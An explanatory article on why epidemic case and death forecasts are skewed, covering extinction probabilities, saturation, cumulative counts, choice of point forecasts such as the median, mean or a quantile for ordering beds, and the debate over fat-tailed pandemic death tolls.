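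### Skewed 14-day forecasts for Austria

A forecast can be very skewed after only two weeks. In *A filtering approach for statistical inference in a stochastic SIR model*, Colaneri, Damian and Frey (2025) fitted a model to Austrian COVID-19 data from May 2020 to June 2022. An SIR model divides the population into susceptible, infectious and removed people (those who are immune or in quarantine). In their model, the logarithm of the transmission rate moves randomly from day to day but tends to return to a long-run average, which keeps the rate from drifting as far as a random walk would. They justify this tendency partly by policy, since governments tightened restrictions when infections were high and loosened them when infections fell.

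They published these forecasts of daily positive tests (as a seven-day average) for 14 days after each date:

| Forecast date | 25% quantile | Median | 75% quantile | 90% quantile | 95% quantile | Mean | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2021 | 989 | 1,316 | 1,960 | 4,257 | 6,581 | 4,412 | 4,736 |
| 17 January 2022 | 10,076 | 18,112 | 35,658 | 57,613 | 82,352 | 29,782 | 33,543 |

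The January forecast is close to lognormal. A lognormal distribution with the same median and 75% quantile would have a mean of about 30,000, almost exactly the published figure.

The December forecast has a much longer upper tail. Its mean of 4,412 is 3.4 times the median and exceeds the 90% quantile, whereas a lognormal distribution matched in the same way would have a mean of only about 1,570. The published quantiles imply that the lowest 90% of outcomes contribute at most 1,705 to the mean, so the top tenth must contribute at least 61% of it. One likely reason for the long tail is that the authors also allowed for uncertainty about how strongly the transmission rate fluctuates. Some simulations would then have used much more volatile rates than others, which lengthens the tails.

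The Omicron variant was about to cause a new wave in December, but the model used only past positive tests and had no information about the variant. The outcome was 3.6 times the median and fell between the 90% and 95% quantiles. The upper quantiles included a wave of this size, but someone who saw only the median would have been badly unprepared for it.

Colaneri and colleagues also checked 20 non-overlapping forecasts. Two outcomes exceeded the 90% quantile, as expected, and none exceeded the 95% quantile, compared with an expected one. But 17 exceeded the median, compared with an expected 10. In this small sample, the upper tail was therefore about right but the medians were usually too low, so model error probably caused some of the distance between the median and the upper quantiles.

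### What limits the upper tail

Exponential growth cannot continue indefinitely. With CDC's prior and no other limits, one infection leads to a median of about 310,000 infections in the twelfth generation, with an upper bound of about 9 million. Ituri, the province at the center of the 2026 outbreak, has only about 4.4 million people, according to McCabe and colleagues.

The first limit is the supply of susceptible people. As more people become immune, an infected person has fewer contacts who can catch the disease, and R falls. *Emergence of the reproduction matrix in epidemic forecasting* points out that a projection from R alone is essentially exponential extrapolation and gives no information about the peak. The paper's forecasts account for depletion, and their uncertainty grows at first, then shrinks once the number of susceptible people has fallen considerably.

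Depletion of susceptible people may take months to matter, however. Boudreau and St-Onge compared a model with unlimited susceptible people to simulations of a population the size of California's. With about 100 initial infections and an R0 of 1.5, the average number of infectious people in the two models did not differ by 5% until day 91. Mooring and colleagues likewise considered it safe to ignore immunity in their three-month Ebola projections, but warned that the model could produce unrealistically large outbreaks over longer periods.

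People usually change their behavior long before they run out of susceptible contacts. In *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County*, Fast, Mekaru and colleagues (2015) studied a Liberian county of about 277,000 people during the 2014 epidemic. They fitted a model to seven weeks of early data and ran it forward to November, including the actual expansion of treatment units but no change in behavior. Half of their 1,000 simulations reached at least 13,411 reported cases, while the county actually reported 623.

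The outbreak did not stop because it ran out of susceptible people, since even 13,411 reported cases would have been only 5% of the population. The team's model fit well once it included growing awareness of the disease, which led people to seek treatment sooner, bury the dead safely and avoid infection. That model had extra adjustable parameters and used data from the whole outbreak, so its better fit does not show that it could have forecast the outbreak. The authors urge caution about the early extrapolation because it rests on so few data. Still, the example suggests that ignoring changes in behavior can raise the whole distribution, including the median, and not only the upper tail.

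The error is smaller when modellers can fit a completed wave. In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted models to COVID-19 deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia from March to July 2020. In all 20 places, the model with constant transmission gave a larger final epidemic size than the model in which people responded to deaths. The median difference was 3 percentage points of the population, and the largest was 7.9. The constant model also gave a lower R0 everywhere, because a single transmission rate had to fit the fast early growth and the later decline. The paper includes a proof that, for the same R0, the final size without a behavioral response is always at least as large as the final size with one.

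Control measures limit the upper tail in a similar way. Large outbreaks attract more money, staff and restrictions than small ones, so the response tends to be strongest in the runs that would otherwise grow largest. A forecaster who includes this feedback has to estimate its strength and timing, which are also uncertain. The response may come late or people may tire of it, so the possibility of control does not justify discarding the upper tail.

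Early data may not show whether growth is already slowing. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* uses a model in which daily new cases equal r × Cᵖ, where C is the cumulative count. Growth is exponential if p is 1 and slower if p is below 1. With 10 days of data, the confidence interval for p ran from about 0.5 to 1.0, but with 20 to 30 days the estimate was around 0.6. Forecasts using these different values of p start out close and then move far apart. Starting from 100 cases and 10 new cases a day, the model gives 272 cases after 10 days if p is 1 and 232 if p is 0.6. After 60 days, it gives about 40,000 if p is 1 and 2,100 if p is 0.6.

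### Saturation can reverse the skew

Suppose at most 20,000 people can catch the disease in the invented outbreak, and growth slows smoothly as total cases approach this limit. With the same 100 initial cases and range of early growth rates, logistic growth (the standard S-shaped curve) gives these forecasts.

| Days ahead | Median without a ceiling | Position | Median with a ceiling | 95% interval with a ceiling | Position |
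|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 215 | 32% | 214 | 100 to 456 | 32% |
| 90 | 1,000 | 9% | 957 | 100 to 6,690 | 13% |
| 180 | 10,000 | 1% | 6,690 | 100 to 19,600 | 34% |
| 270 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 16,700 | 100 to 20,000 | 83% |

At 30 days the ceiling hardly matters. At 90 days it lowers the upper bound by a third but the median by only 4%, so a model without the ceiling mainly exaggerates the upper tail. By day 270 most of the possible outbreaks are close to 20,000 cases, and the remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether slow growth kept the total well below that. The long tail is now on the low side, and the median is near the upper bound.

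The same reversal can happen in a forecast of the final size when that size depends on R. In a basic SIR model with no behavioral response or control, an epidemic eventually infects 41% of the population if R0 is 1.29, about 80% if it is 2, and 94% if it is 3.06. The median final size is therefore about 72% of the way up its interval, whereas the same range of R0 put the median forecast 7% of the way up after six generations of unrestricted growth.

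## What if the outbreak may die out, or the count can only rise?

At the start of an outbreak, the predictive distribution would be skewed even if the forecaster knew every parameter exactly, because a virus that has infected one or two people may disappear before it spreads. Epidemiologists study the chance that an outbreak dies out with a branching process, a model in which each infected person independently infects a random number of others. The model assumes that susceptible people never run out and don't change their behavior, so it is best suited to the early generations of an outbreak.

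The offspring distribution gives the probability that one patient infects nobody, one person, two people and so on. Modellers usually choose a negative binomial distribution, in which the probability of infecting n people is

p(n) = Γ(n + k) / (n! × Γ(k)) × (k / (k + R))^k × (R / (k + R))^n

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The mean is R and the variance is R + R²/k, so a small dispersion parameter k means a few people cause most infections. For early COVID-19, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put k at about 0.1, with a 95% credible interval from 0.05 to 0.2 if R0 was 2.5. At that value of k, about 10% of infected people may cause 80% of transmission.

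### The probability that an outbreak dies out

Suppose one infected person arrives in a town, with R = 2 and k = 0.1. For n = 0 the formula reduces to (1 + R/k)^(−k) = 21^(−0.1) ≈ 0.74. So although infected people infect two others on average, there is a 74% chance that the person who arrives infects nobody.

Others die out after a few more infections. Let q be the probability that the chain of infections started by one person eventually ends. Boudreau, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks*, derive q by considering each possible number of people whom the first patient infects. If that number is zero, the outbreak is over. If it is one, that person's chain must also end, which has probability q. If it is two, both chains must end, which has probability q². Adding up the cases gives

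q = p(0) + p(1)q + p(2)q² + …

and for the negative binomial distribution the sum simplifies to

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

This equation always has the solution q = 1. When R is above one, it also has a smaller solution, which is the extinction probability. We can find it by starting with q = 0, calculating the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the new q. With R = 2 and k = 0.1, this gives 0.74, 0.83, 0.86 and 0.88, and eventually settles at 0.89. Each value is also the probability that the outbreak has ended by that generation, so most outbreaks that die out do so almost immediately.

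The final size of the outbreak, including the first case, is therefore 1 with a probability of 74%. The median and the lower bound of the 95% interval are both 1, so the median's position in the interval is zero. The upper bound comes from the 11% of introductions that take off. If the town has 10,000 equally susceptible people and nobody responds to the epidemic, about 80% of them catch the disease in such an outbreak, and the upper bound is roughly 8,000. The mean is about 875, although hardly any simulated outbreak would end near that number.

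The same R gives very different results for other values of k:

| k (with R = 2) | First case infects nobody | Outbreak dies out | Outbreak takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74% | 89% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 64% | 36% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Infinite (Poisson distribution) | 14% | 20% | 80% |

Chance extinction matters less when the outbreak starts with more cases, because every chain of transmission has to end for the outbreak to die out. With n independent cases, the extinction probability is qⁿ. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* gives the special case in which k is 1 and the probability of a major epidemic is 1 − (1/R0)ⁿ. In the example with k = 0.1, the outbreak dies out with a probability of 56% if it starts with five cases and 44% if it starts with seven. Two extra cases therefore move the median from well under a hundred to thousands. From 32 cases on,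 the extinction probability is below 2.5%, so extinction no longer determines the lower bound of a 95% interval. Here n counts only people who can still infect others, and there may be far fewer of them than cases recorded so far.

### Why such a forecast needs two parts

According to *Estimating the Probability of a Major Outbreak*, the distribution of final outbreak sizes has two peaks when R0 is above one, and the trough between them divides minor outbreaks from major ones. The peaks are harder to tell apart when R0 is only slightly above one.

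*Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* points out that the sizes of small outbreaks do not depend on population size, while the number infected in a large epidemic is proportional to it. In a town of 20,000, the upper bound in the example would be about 16,000 instead of 8,000, but the median would still be 1.

A single interval doesn't show this structure, and its width depends heavily on the level chosen. In the town of 10,000, the central 75% interval runs from 1 to about 20 cases, while the central 80% interval runs from 1 to more than 7,000. A single factor F can't describe the distribution either, because F describes a lognormal distribution, which has only one peak.

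A forecast is clearer if it gives the extinction probability first and then a separate distribution for outbreaks that take off. For the town, it would give an 89% probability that the outbreak dies out, almost always with ten cases or fewer, and an 11% probability of an epidemic that infects about 8,000 people. The forecaster has to say where the line between the two outcomes is. *Modeling the effectiveness of RT-PCR, RT-LAMP, and antigen testing strategies*, for example, counts a simulated COVID-19 epidemic as major if it reaches 1,000 cumulative cases within 300 days. In the town, any line between about 100 and several thousand cases would give nearly the same probabilities, because almost no outbreaks end in that range.

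### How much chance remains when the parameters are known

If R is below one, every outbreak dies out, but its final size can still be very hard to predict. Drake (2005), in *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, studied a model in which patients infect others at a constant rate until they recover or health workers isolate them. He measured precision by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Starting from one case, the mean final size is 1/(1 − R) and

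(coefficient of variation)² = R(1 + R) / (1 − R)

The coefficient of variation is 1 when R is about 0.41, meaning the removal rate is about 2.41 times the rate of infectious contacts. For any higher R, the standard deviation is larger than the mean.

In this model, the first patient infects nobody with probability 1/(1 + R). This is more than half whenever R is below one, so the median final size is 1, the smallest possible value. At R = 0.9, the mean is 10, the coefficient of variation is 4.1 and the 95% interval runs from 1 to about 80.

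Drake also modelled outbreaks that begin with an R0 of 2 or about 1.1 and come under control after a delay, when R falls to 0.5. The coefficient of variation was above 1 in both examples and increased with the delay. It was larger for the outbreak with the lower R0, even though that outbreak was smaller on average. Drake's calculations assume that the forecaster knows the rates exactly, so real forecasts should be even less precise.

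This limit applies mainly to outbreaks that start with very few cases. If n people independently start chains of infection, the coefficient of variation falls by a factor of √n. At R = 0.9, 100 infected people lead to 1,000 cases on average, with a coefficient of variation of 0.41. Chance would still matter, but usually much less than uncertainty about R.

Nipah virus, which spreads from bats to people in South Asia, shows how skewed real outbreak sizes can be. *Transmission dynamics of Nipah virus in Bangladesh and India, 2001–2026* (Kim, Mogasale and colleagues, 2026) covers 67 reported outbreaks with 323 cases. Forty of the outbreaks were single cases with no onward transmission, so the median size was 1, while the mean was 4.8 and the largest outbreak had 67 cases. The true skew may be even greater, because investigators are more likely to document a large cluster than an isolated case.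 The Bangladeshi authorities reported 137 more cases than the review could include. If all of these were isolated cases, 87% of the outbreaks would have ended with the first patient.

Kim and colleagues estimated a median R of 0.43 and a k of 0.04. In Drake's model, where k is effectively 1, an R of 0.43 gives a coefficient of variation of about 1.04. Lowering k to 0.04 raises the coefficient to about 3, so most of the unpredictability in such outbreaks comes from uneven transmission.

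### Uneven transmission and the size of large epidemics

*Beyond R0* (Hébert-Dufresne, Althouse and colleagues, 2020) argues that a disease with a lower R0 can be more likely to cause an epidemic, and can cause a larger one, if it spreads more evenly. Estimates compiled by Boudreau and colleagues illustrate the difference in probability. Influenza in Italy in 2009 had an R0 of 1.32 and a k of about 8, so a single introduction had a 37% to 42% probability of starting an epidemic. For early SARS-CoV-2 in China, which had an R0 of 2.5, the probability was only 6% to 21% because k was about 0.1.

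Whether uneven transmission also makes large epidemics smaller depends on who the superspreaders are. In the network model of Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, infection can pass in either direction between contacts, so people with many contacts infect many others and are also likely to catch the disease early. Once they are immune, the virus spreads much less easily among everyone else. With R = 2 and k = 0.1, the epidemic would stop after infecting 11% to 13% of the population, depending on how the model treats the first patient.

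The earlier figure of 80% assumes that people differ in how many others they infect but are all equally likely to catch the disease. The share infected in a large epidemic then does not depend on k. For the town of 10,000, the upper bound is about 8,000 under this assumption and 1,100 to 1,300 under the other, while the median is 1 under both.

Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues compared the two approaches for six diseases. The standard formula, which uses only R0, predicted too many infections, while the network model's estimates were consistent with the reported shares of people infected. For COVID-19 with an R0 of 2.5, the standard formula predicted that 89% of people would catch the disease. The network model's prediction was close to the roughly 15% found in a German municipality and among women giving birth at two hospitals.

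The COVID-19 comparison is weak evidence for the network model, since restrictions and caution in early 2020 could also explain why so few people had caught the virus. The estimates of R0, k and the share infected also often came from different populations, as noted in the paper. The paper's comparison of two COVID-19 outbreaks in groups of roughly similar size is more convincing. On a fishing vessel, where everyone mixed closely, 86% of people caught the virus, compared with 14% in a school. So k depends on the setting as well as the virus, and a forecaster cannot simply take it from an earlier outbreak.

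At R = 2.5, the probability of takeoff rises from about 7.5% to 24% as k increases from 0.05 to 0.2, the range of the credible interval for COVID-19. Boudreau and colleagues tested how errors in the offspring distribution affect the extinction probability. When k was above about 0.3, the extinction probability was most sensitive to these errors near R = 1, as theory would suggest. When transmission was more uneven (lower k), it was most sensitive at higher values of R, so these errors can still distort the forecast even when R is known to be well above one.

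### The hantavirus outbreak on the MV Hondius

In April 2026, Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to spread from person to person, caused an outbreak on the cruise ship MV Hondius. By 27 May there were 13 cases and three deaths among the 149 people on board. In *Cruise Ship-Associated Andes Virus Cluster aboard MV Hondius, 2026*, Subedi, Karami and colleagues (2026) simulated the outbreak 1,000 times under each of four assumptions about who was infected at boarding. Each simulation covered 45 days, and they counted it as a takeoff if it had five or more infections.

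The first four columns below come from their results. The last divides the probability of reaching 13 infections by the probability of takeoff.

| Infected at boarding | Median, all runs (middle 50%) | Takeoff | 13 or more, all runs | 13 or more, if the outbreak takes off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One incubating, R0 = 0.70 | 1 (1 to 2) | 3.7% | 0% | 0% |
| One infectious, R0 = 2.12 | 3.5 (1 to 7.25) | 42.5% | 7.6% | 18% |
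| One incubating, R0 = 2.12 | 3 (1 to 6) | 33.2% | 4.2% | 13% |
| Two incubating, R0 = 2.12 | 5 (3 to 9) | 58.5% | 11.6% | 20% |

Among the three scenarios with an R0 of 2.12, the probability of reaching 13 infections varies almost threefold when all runs are counted, but only from 13% to 20% among runs that take off. Much of the difference between the scenarios therefore comes from how likely the outbreak is to take off. Counting only those runs also raises the median. With one incubating passenger and an R0 of 2.12, the median of all runs is 3, but the quantiles imply a median between 6 and 12 among runs that take off.

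The last column is the fairer test of whether the model can explain what happened, because researchers analysed this ship for its noticeable outbreak and would probably have ignored a ship on which only one traveller fell ill. The results for all runs are the right ones to use for a forecast made at boarding.

Subedi and colleagues label runs that stay below five infections as extinct, but some of these outbreaks had probably not finished. In the model, the incubation period averages 18 days and the infectious period 8 days, so a generation takes about 26 days. If R0 stayed at 2.12 and the population were large, two initial infections would eventually cause a large outbreak with probability 1 − (1/2.12)², or 78%. In the simulations without a change in transmission, only 59% had reached five infections by day 45, so roughly a fifth of the runs were probably still small but not over. Forecasters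 should check whether anyone is still infected at the end of a run before calling it extinct.

The team also fitted the model to the weekly cases on the ship and kept the 1% of 100,000 simulations that matched best. These had a median total of 10 cases and a 90% interval from 7 to 15, so the median was 37% of the way from the lower bound to the upper. Fitting to an outbreak that has already grown removes nearly all the runs that die out with one or two cases. CDC's Ebola projections similarly kept only simulations that matched the deaths so far.

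### Cumulative counts can only rise

The totals for the ship include the people infected at boarding, so in the scenario with two such passengers, no run can end below 2. Every forecast of a cumulative total has a lower limit like this, and it matters more as cases accumulate.

Suppose an outbreak has 900 cases so far, and the forecast for new cases over the next month has a median of 100 and a 95% interval from 10 to 1,000. Adding the 900 existing cases to each number gives the forecast for the total:

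| Forecast | Lower bound | Median | Upper bound | Position of the median | Position on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cases | 910 | 1,000 | 1,900 | 9% | 13% |
| New cases | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9% | 50% |

If 900 people have already had the disease and the median forecast of the final total is 1,000, the lower bound can be at most 100 cases below the median, while the upper bound can be much further above it. A symmetric interval of 1,000 plus or minus 900 would include totals from 100 to 899, which are impossible.

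Subtracting the 900 existing cases from all three numbers leaves the distances between them unchanged, so on the ordinary scale the median is 9% of the way up the interval in both forecasts. On a log scale, the subtraction moves the median from near the bottom of the interval to the center. The skew in the new cases is the ordinary result of multiplication, which was hard to see when the existing cases were included.

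The total also makes the future look much more certain than it is. Its upper bound is only about twice its lower bound, while the upper bound for new cases is a hundred times the lower one. A hospital that needs to know how many patients to expect next month should use the forecast of new cases. Boudreau and St-Onge model new cases directly by resetting their count to zero at every time step.

Subtracting past cases from the total can also reveal that the outbreak may stop immediately. The invented forecast is symmetric on a log scale, but if 100 of its cases have already occurred, the interval for new cases runs from 0 to 9,900 with a median of 900. Because the lower bound is zero, the forecaster should check whether many simulations die out.

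Both causes can operate at once. Suppose 900 people have had the disease but only five can still infect others, with R = 2 and k = 0.1. The probability that none of the five infects anyone is 22%, so the lower bound of the total is exactly 900. The probability that the outbreak takes off again is 44%. Extinction depends on the five active infections, so it can be likely even when the total is large.

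A reported total can occasionally fall, for example when laboratory tests rule out suspected cases. The floor is firm only for confirmed cases.

### Telling the causes apart

Anyone who has the individual simulations can start with a histogram on a log scale. The twenty runs of the invented forecast form a single symmetric peak, while the outbreaks started by one person in the town of 10,000 form two peaks with almost nothing between them:

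| Final size, invented forecast | Share of runs | Final size, town | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 316 | 15% | 1 to 10 | 86% |
| 317 to 1,000 | 35% | 11 to 100 | 3% |
| 1,001 to 3,162 | 35% | 101 to 1,000 | less than 0.1% |
| 3,163 to 10,000 | 15% | 1,001 to 10,000 | 11% |

Next, the forecaster can calculate the share of runs in which the outbreak has ended well before the target date, with nobody left infected or incubating. If this share is large, chance extinction is lowering the median, and the forecast should give separate results for outbreaks that take off. This check is especially useful when R is near one, because the two peaks may then overlap in the histogram.

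If the count can only rise, the forecast has a single peak just above the current count and a long tail above that. If the peak becomes roughly symmetric on a log scale after the forecaster subtracts the existing cases, multiplicative growth explains the remaining skew. If many simulation runs still cluster at or near zero new cases, extinction probably also contributes to the skew.

Readers can subtract the current count from the published median and interval themselves if that count is known. When it is an estimate, as it was for infections in the 2026 Ebola outbreak, the forecaster has to subtract each simulation's own starting count before calculating the median and interval. Readers also cannot tell from the median and interval whether the distribution has two peaks, so they have to ask the forecaster for the share of runs that ended early.

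## Which single number should a skewed forecast give?

A headline or an order for hospital beds needs one number, and a skewed forecast has several candidates. If the invented forecast is exactly lognormal, with a median m of 1,000 cases and σ of about 1.17, a forecaster could defend any of these four:

| Candidate | Formula | Cases | Probability of more cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | m × e^(−σ²) | 250 | 88% |
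| Median | m | 1,000 | 50% |
| Mean | m × e^(σ²/2) | 2,000 | 28% |
| 90% quantile | m × e^(1.28σ) | 4,500 | 10% |

The mode is the most probable outcome, and the median is equally likely to be too high or too low. The mean, at the 72nd percentile, is the average outcome over many outbreaks with this same forecast. The 90% quantile is a sensible number to prepare for if running short would be much worse than having too much. All four come from the same forecast, so two experts who agree completely about the outbreak could publish "best estimates" that differ eighteenfold.

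### Each candidate minimizes a different kind of error

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that no forecast can be called "best" until someone specifies how heavily to penalize each error. Suppose the penalty is the absolute error, the number of cases by which the forecast misses. Raising the forecast by one case reduces the error by one if the outcome is higher and increases it by one if the outcome is lower. Raising it therefore reduces the expected error until the forecast reaches the median, where higher and lower outcomes are equally likely.

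If forecasts are scored by squared error, a miss of 2,000 cases counts four times as much as a miss of 1,000. The best forecast is then the mean, which is higher than the median because of the rare, very large outbreaks.

| Forecast | Average absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1,770 | 3,860 |
| 1,000 | 1,520 | 3,580 |
| 2,000 | 1,770 | 3,440 |
| 4,500 | 3,430 | 4,260 |

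The mode is the best choice if a forecast counts as correct only when it is very close to the outcome. A forecast of 250, the mode, has a 13% chance of being within 100 cases of the outcome, about twice the chance for a forecast of 1,000. But few people would judge an epidemic forecast so strictly. Gneiting cites a proposal from survival analysis to accept predictions within a factor of two, so that a prediction of two months is accepted if the patient dies after one to four months. The median of the invented forecast is best by that standard, with a 44% chance of being accepted, compared with 38% for the mean and 24% for the mode.

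Percentage errors favor low forecasts. If the forecast is 1,000 cases and the outcome is 100, the error is 900% of the outcome, but if the outcome is 10,000, the error is only 90%. For a lognormal distribution, the forecast with the smallest average percentage error is m × e^(−σ²), which here is 250 cases, the same as the mode. Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the outcome favors high forecasts, and the best forecast becomes about 4,000. The distortion is small when uncertainty is small, so with an F of 1.5, the forecast that minimizes percentage error is only 4% below the median.

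Gneiting shows that a badly chosen error measure can mislead, using three simulated forecasters of a volatile share price. An expert knows the true process and always forecasts the mean, an "optimist" always forecasts 5, and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist beat the expert narrowly on absolute error (0.96 to 0.97) and easily on percentage error, while the optimist won when the errors were divided by the forecast. The expert had the lowest score only on squared error, the measure that suits a mean. Gneiting therefore recommends either telling forecasters in advance how they will be scored or asking them for a named quantity, such as the median.

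### How many beds to order

Suppose the invented outbreak will need one treatment bed for every ten cases. The number of beds needed has a median of 100 and a 95% interval from 10 to 1,000. The health ministry must order the beds now, and each missing bed costs it nine times as much as an unused one.

An extra bed is worth ordering as long as the expected saving exceeds the expected waste. If p is the probability that patients will need the extra bed, the saving is 9p and the waste is 1 − p. These are equal when p is 10%, so the ministry should stop at the 90% quantile, which is about 450 beds. For a shortage cost b and a surplus cost h, the best order is the quantile at

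b / (b + h) = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many newspapers to buy before knowing the day's demand. The next table shows the average result of each possible order, with losses measured in units of one empty bed.

| Beds ordered | Average shortage | Average surplus | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (mode) | 175.5 | 1.1 | 1,581 |
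| 100 (median) | 125.5 | 26.1 | 1,155 |
| 200 (mean) | 88.2 | 88.8 | 882 |
| 450 (90% quantile) | 46.2 | 296.8 | 713 |

Ordering 450 beds costs 38% less on average than ordering 100. But in half of all outcomes, at least 350 of the 450 beds stay empty, so the order may look like a mistake even though it was the right decision.

The best order depends heavily on the cost ratio. It would be 221 beds if a shortage were three times as costly as a surplus, and about 1,540 if it were 99 times as costly. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, write the same rule as 1 − C/L, where C is the price of a bed and L is the loss from a patient going without one. In the example L is 10 rather than 9, because the ministry doesn't pay for a bed it didn't order.

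*Learning When to Restart* (2025) applies the rule to real hospital data on emergency patients and demand for COVID-19 tests. In *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions*, Cheng, Argon and colleagues (2026) simulated a large emergency department that requested ward beds before doctors had decided whom to admit. The three methods they tested for choosing the number of beds reduced the average wait for a ward bed by 30% to 70%. A newsvendor-type rule best balanced waiting patients against idle beds.

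The rule assumes that the amount ordered does not change the outcome. For this reason, Gerding and colleagues limit their analysis to resources such as beds, oxygen and ventilators. Vaccines would change the number of people who fall ill, so a planner would need a separate forecast for each possible vaccine order.

### Adding up regions

A national planner may want to add up regional forecasts. This works for means but generally not for medians.

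Suppose each of two regions will have 10, 100 or 1,000 cases, with equal probability, and that the regions are independent. Each has a median of 100 and a mean of 370. The nine equally likely totals are

20, 110, 110, 200, 1,010, 1,010, 1,100, 1,100, 2,000

The mean total is 740, twice 370. The median total is 1,010, about five times the sum of the two medians, because the total is low only if neither region has a large outbreak.

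If the two regions always had the same number of cases, the total would be 20, 200 or 2,000, and the medians would add up correctly. The median total therefore depends on how closely the regions' outbreaks are linked, while the mean total does not. For ten independent regions that each have the invented forecast, the medians add up to 10,000 cases, but the total has a median of roughly 17,000 and a mean of about 20,000. A planner who has only the regional medians cannot calculate the national median.

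A national budget should use the mean. If every case costs the same to treat, the expected bill is the mean number of cases multiplied by the cost per case, whether or not case counts are correlated across regions.

A ministry with a fixed number of beds may not have enough to cover the 90% quantile in every region. Gerding and colleagues show that the expected number of patients without a bed is lowest when every region has the same probability of running short. They tested this by dividing a hypothetical 15,000 beds among US states using forecasts from the 2021–22 Omicron wave. Over 13 weeks, no individual model did better on average than dividing the beds by population, although a combination of models did.

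### Why one run at central values does not give the mean

The average of a model's results across the possible parameter values usually differs from its result for the average parameters. Running the model once with every parameter at its central value therefore usually doesn't give the expected outcome, although forecasters sometimes call it that.

Suppose the growth rate in the invented outbreak is equally likely to be zero, 2.56% or 5.12% a day. After 90 days, the three possible outcomes are 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cases, and their mean is 3,700. The central run, which uses the average rate, gives 1,000 cases, which is the median here because a higher growth rate always means more cases. With the full normal distribution of rates, the mean is about 2,000 because most rates are closer to the center.

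Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, conclude that errors in growth rates raise the expected number of deaths. This holds while growth is exponential, but saturation can reverse the effect. The three final sizes from the basic SIR model, 41%, 80% and 94% of the population, average 72%, which is less than the 80% for the middle value of R0.

When an outbreak may die out early, a central run can be far from both the mean and the median. For the town of 10,000 people, a model that ignores random variation would predict about 8,000 infections, while the mean is about 875 and the median is 1.

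### When a few runs determine the mean

Averaging many simulated outbreaks gives the mean, but it may take a very large number of runs. In a lognormal distribution, half of the mean comes from outcomes above m × e^(σ²). In the invented 90-day forecast, this half comes from the 12% of outcomes above about 4,000 cases. With 500 runs, the standard error of the mean is about 150 cases, or 8%, which is good enough for most purposes.

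At 180 days, if nothing limits growth, the mean is 158,000 cases, and half of it comes from outbreaks of more than 2.5 million cases, which have a probability of only 0.9%. About five runs in 500 will be that large, and their number and size largely determine the average. With 500 runs, the standard error of the mean is 71% of its value. Most sets of 500 runs will underestimate the mean, and a few will greatly overestimate it. The standard error of the median is only about 13% of its value.

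More runs reduce this problem, but the mean still depends on the probabilities of extreme outbreaks, and modellers have hardly any data to check those probabilities against. Even a precisely calculated mean may therefore be badly wrong.

### Means that do not exist

Some distributions have no finite mean. Suppose an epidemic kills at least 1,000 people, and the probability of more than x deaths is 1,000/x. Then 90% of epidemics kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people, and these contribute about 2,300 deaths to the mean. Another 9% kill between 10,000 and 100,000. They are a tenth as common but ten times as large, so they also contribute about 2,300. Each further tenfold range adds the same amount, so without an upper limit on deaths the mean is infinite.

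In a power law, the probability of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x^α, and the mean is finite only if α is greater than 1. A lognormal distribution has a finite mean however large σ is.

A quite ordinary distribution of growth rates can produce a power law. In Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), the growth rate follows roughly an exponential distribution, in which high values become rarer at a steady rate, yet the resulting number of deaths has no defined mean. If the average growth rate is g per day and the horizon is T days, then

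α = 1 / (gT)

With the invented outbreak's average growth rate of 2.56% a day, α falls to 1 after 39 days, and from then on the forecast's mean is infinite. If the growth rate is normally distributed instead, the mean is finite at every horizon. A forecaster could hardly use early case counts to distinguish these two distributions at the highest growth rates.

The median and other quantiles exist in either case. *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024) points out that if the mean demand is infinite, so is the expected loss from any order. But 100 extra beds can reduce a shortage by at most 100 beds, so the difference in expected loss between two orders is finite. The ministry can therefore still compare orders, and the 90% quantile remains the best choice.

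### The dispute over pandemic point forecasts

Whether real epidemics have such extreme tails was debated publicly in 2020. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. They fitted a power-law tail to the roughly one-third of epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths and estimated 1/α at 1.62 (standard error 0.52). The mean is infinite if 1/α is 1 or more. The estimate is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, so the data are also compatible with a finite mean, and Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that more data could point that way.

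The true mean must be finite, because no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb accounted for this limit by stretching the scale so that the world population, 7.7 billion, corresponded to infinity. They fitted the tail on the stretched scale and then converted the result back. This gave a mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics in the tail, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million for the same epidemics, and a mean of about 7 million for all epidemics in the collection.

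The population limit makes the mean finite but not reliable. With the estimated α, halving the assumed limit would lower the mean of 20.1 million by about a quarter, although no recorded epidemic has come close to either limit.

Taleb and colleagues argue that single-number forecasts of pandemics mislead even when they are right. They give the example of a lognormal distribution in which 85% of outcomes fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of the mean. They want policy to focus on extremes, as Dutch engineers do when they build dykes for the highest plausible sea level instead of the average. They also object to judging forecasts by outcomes when the forecast may have prompted people to act differently.

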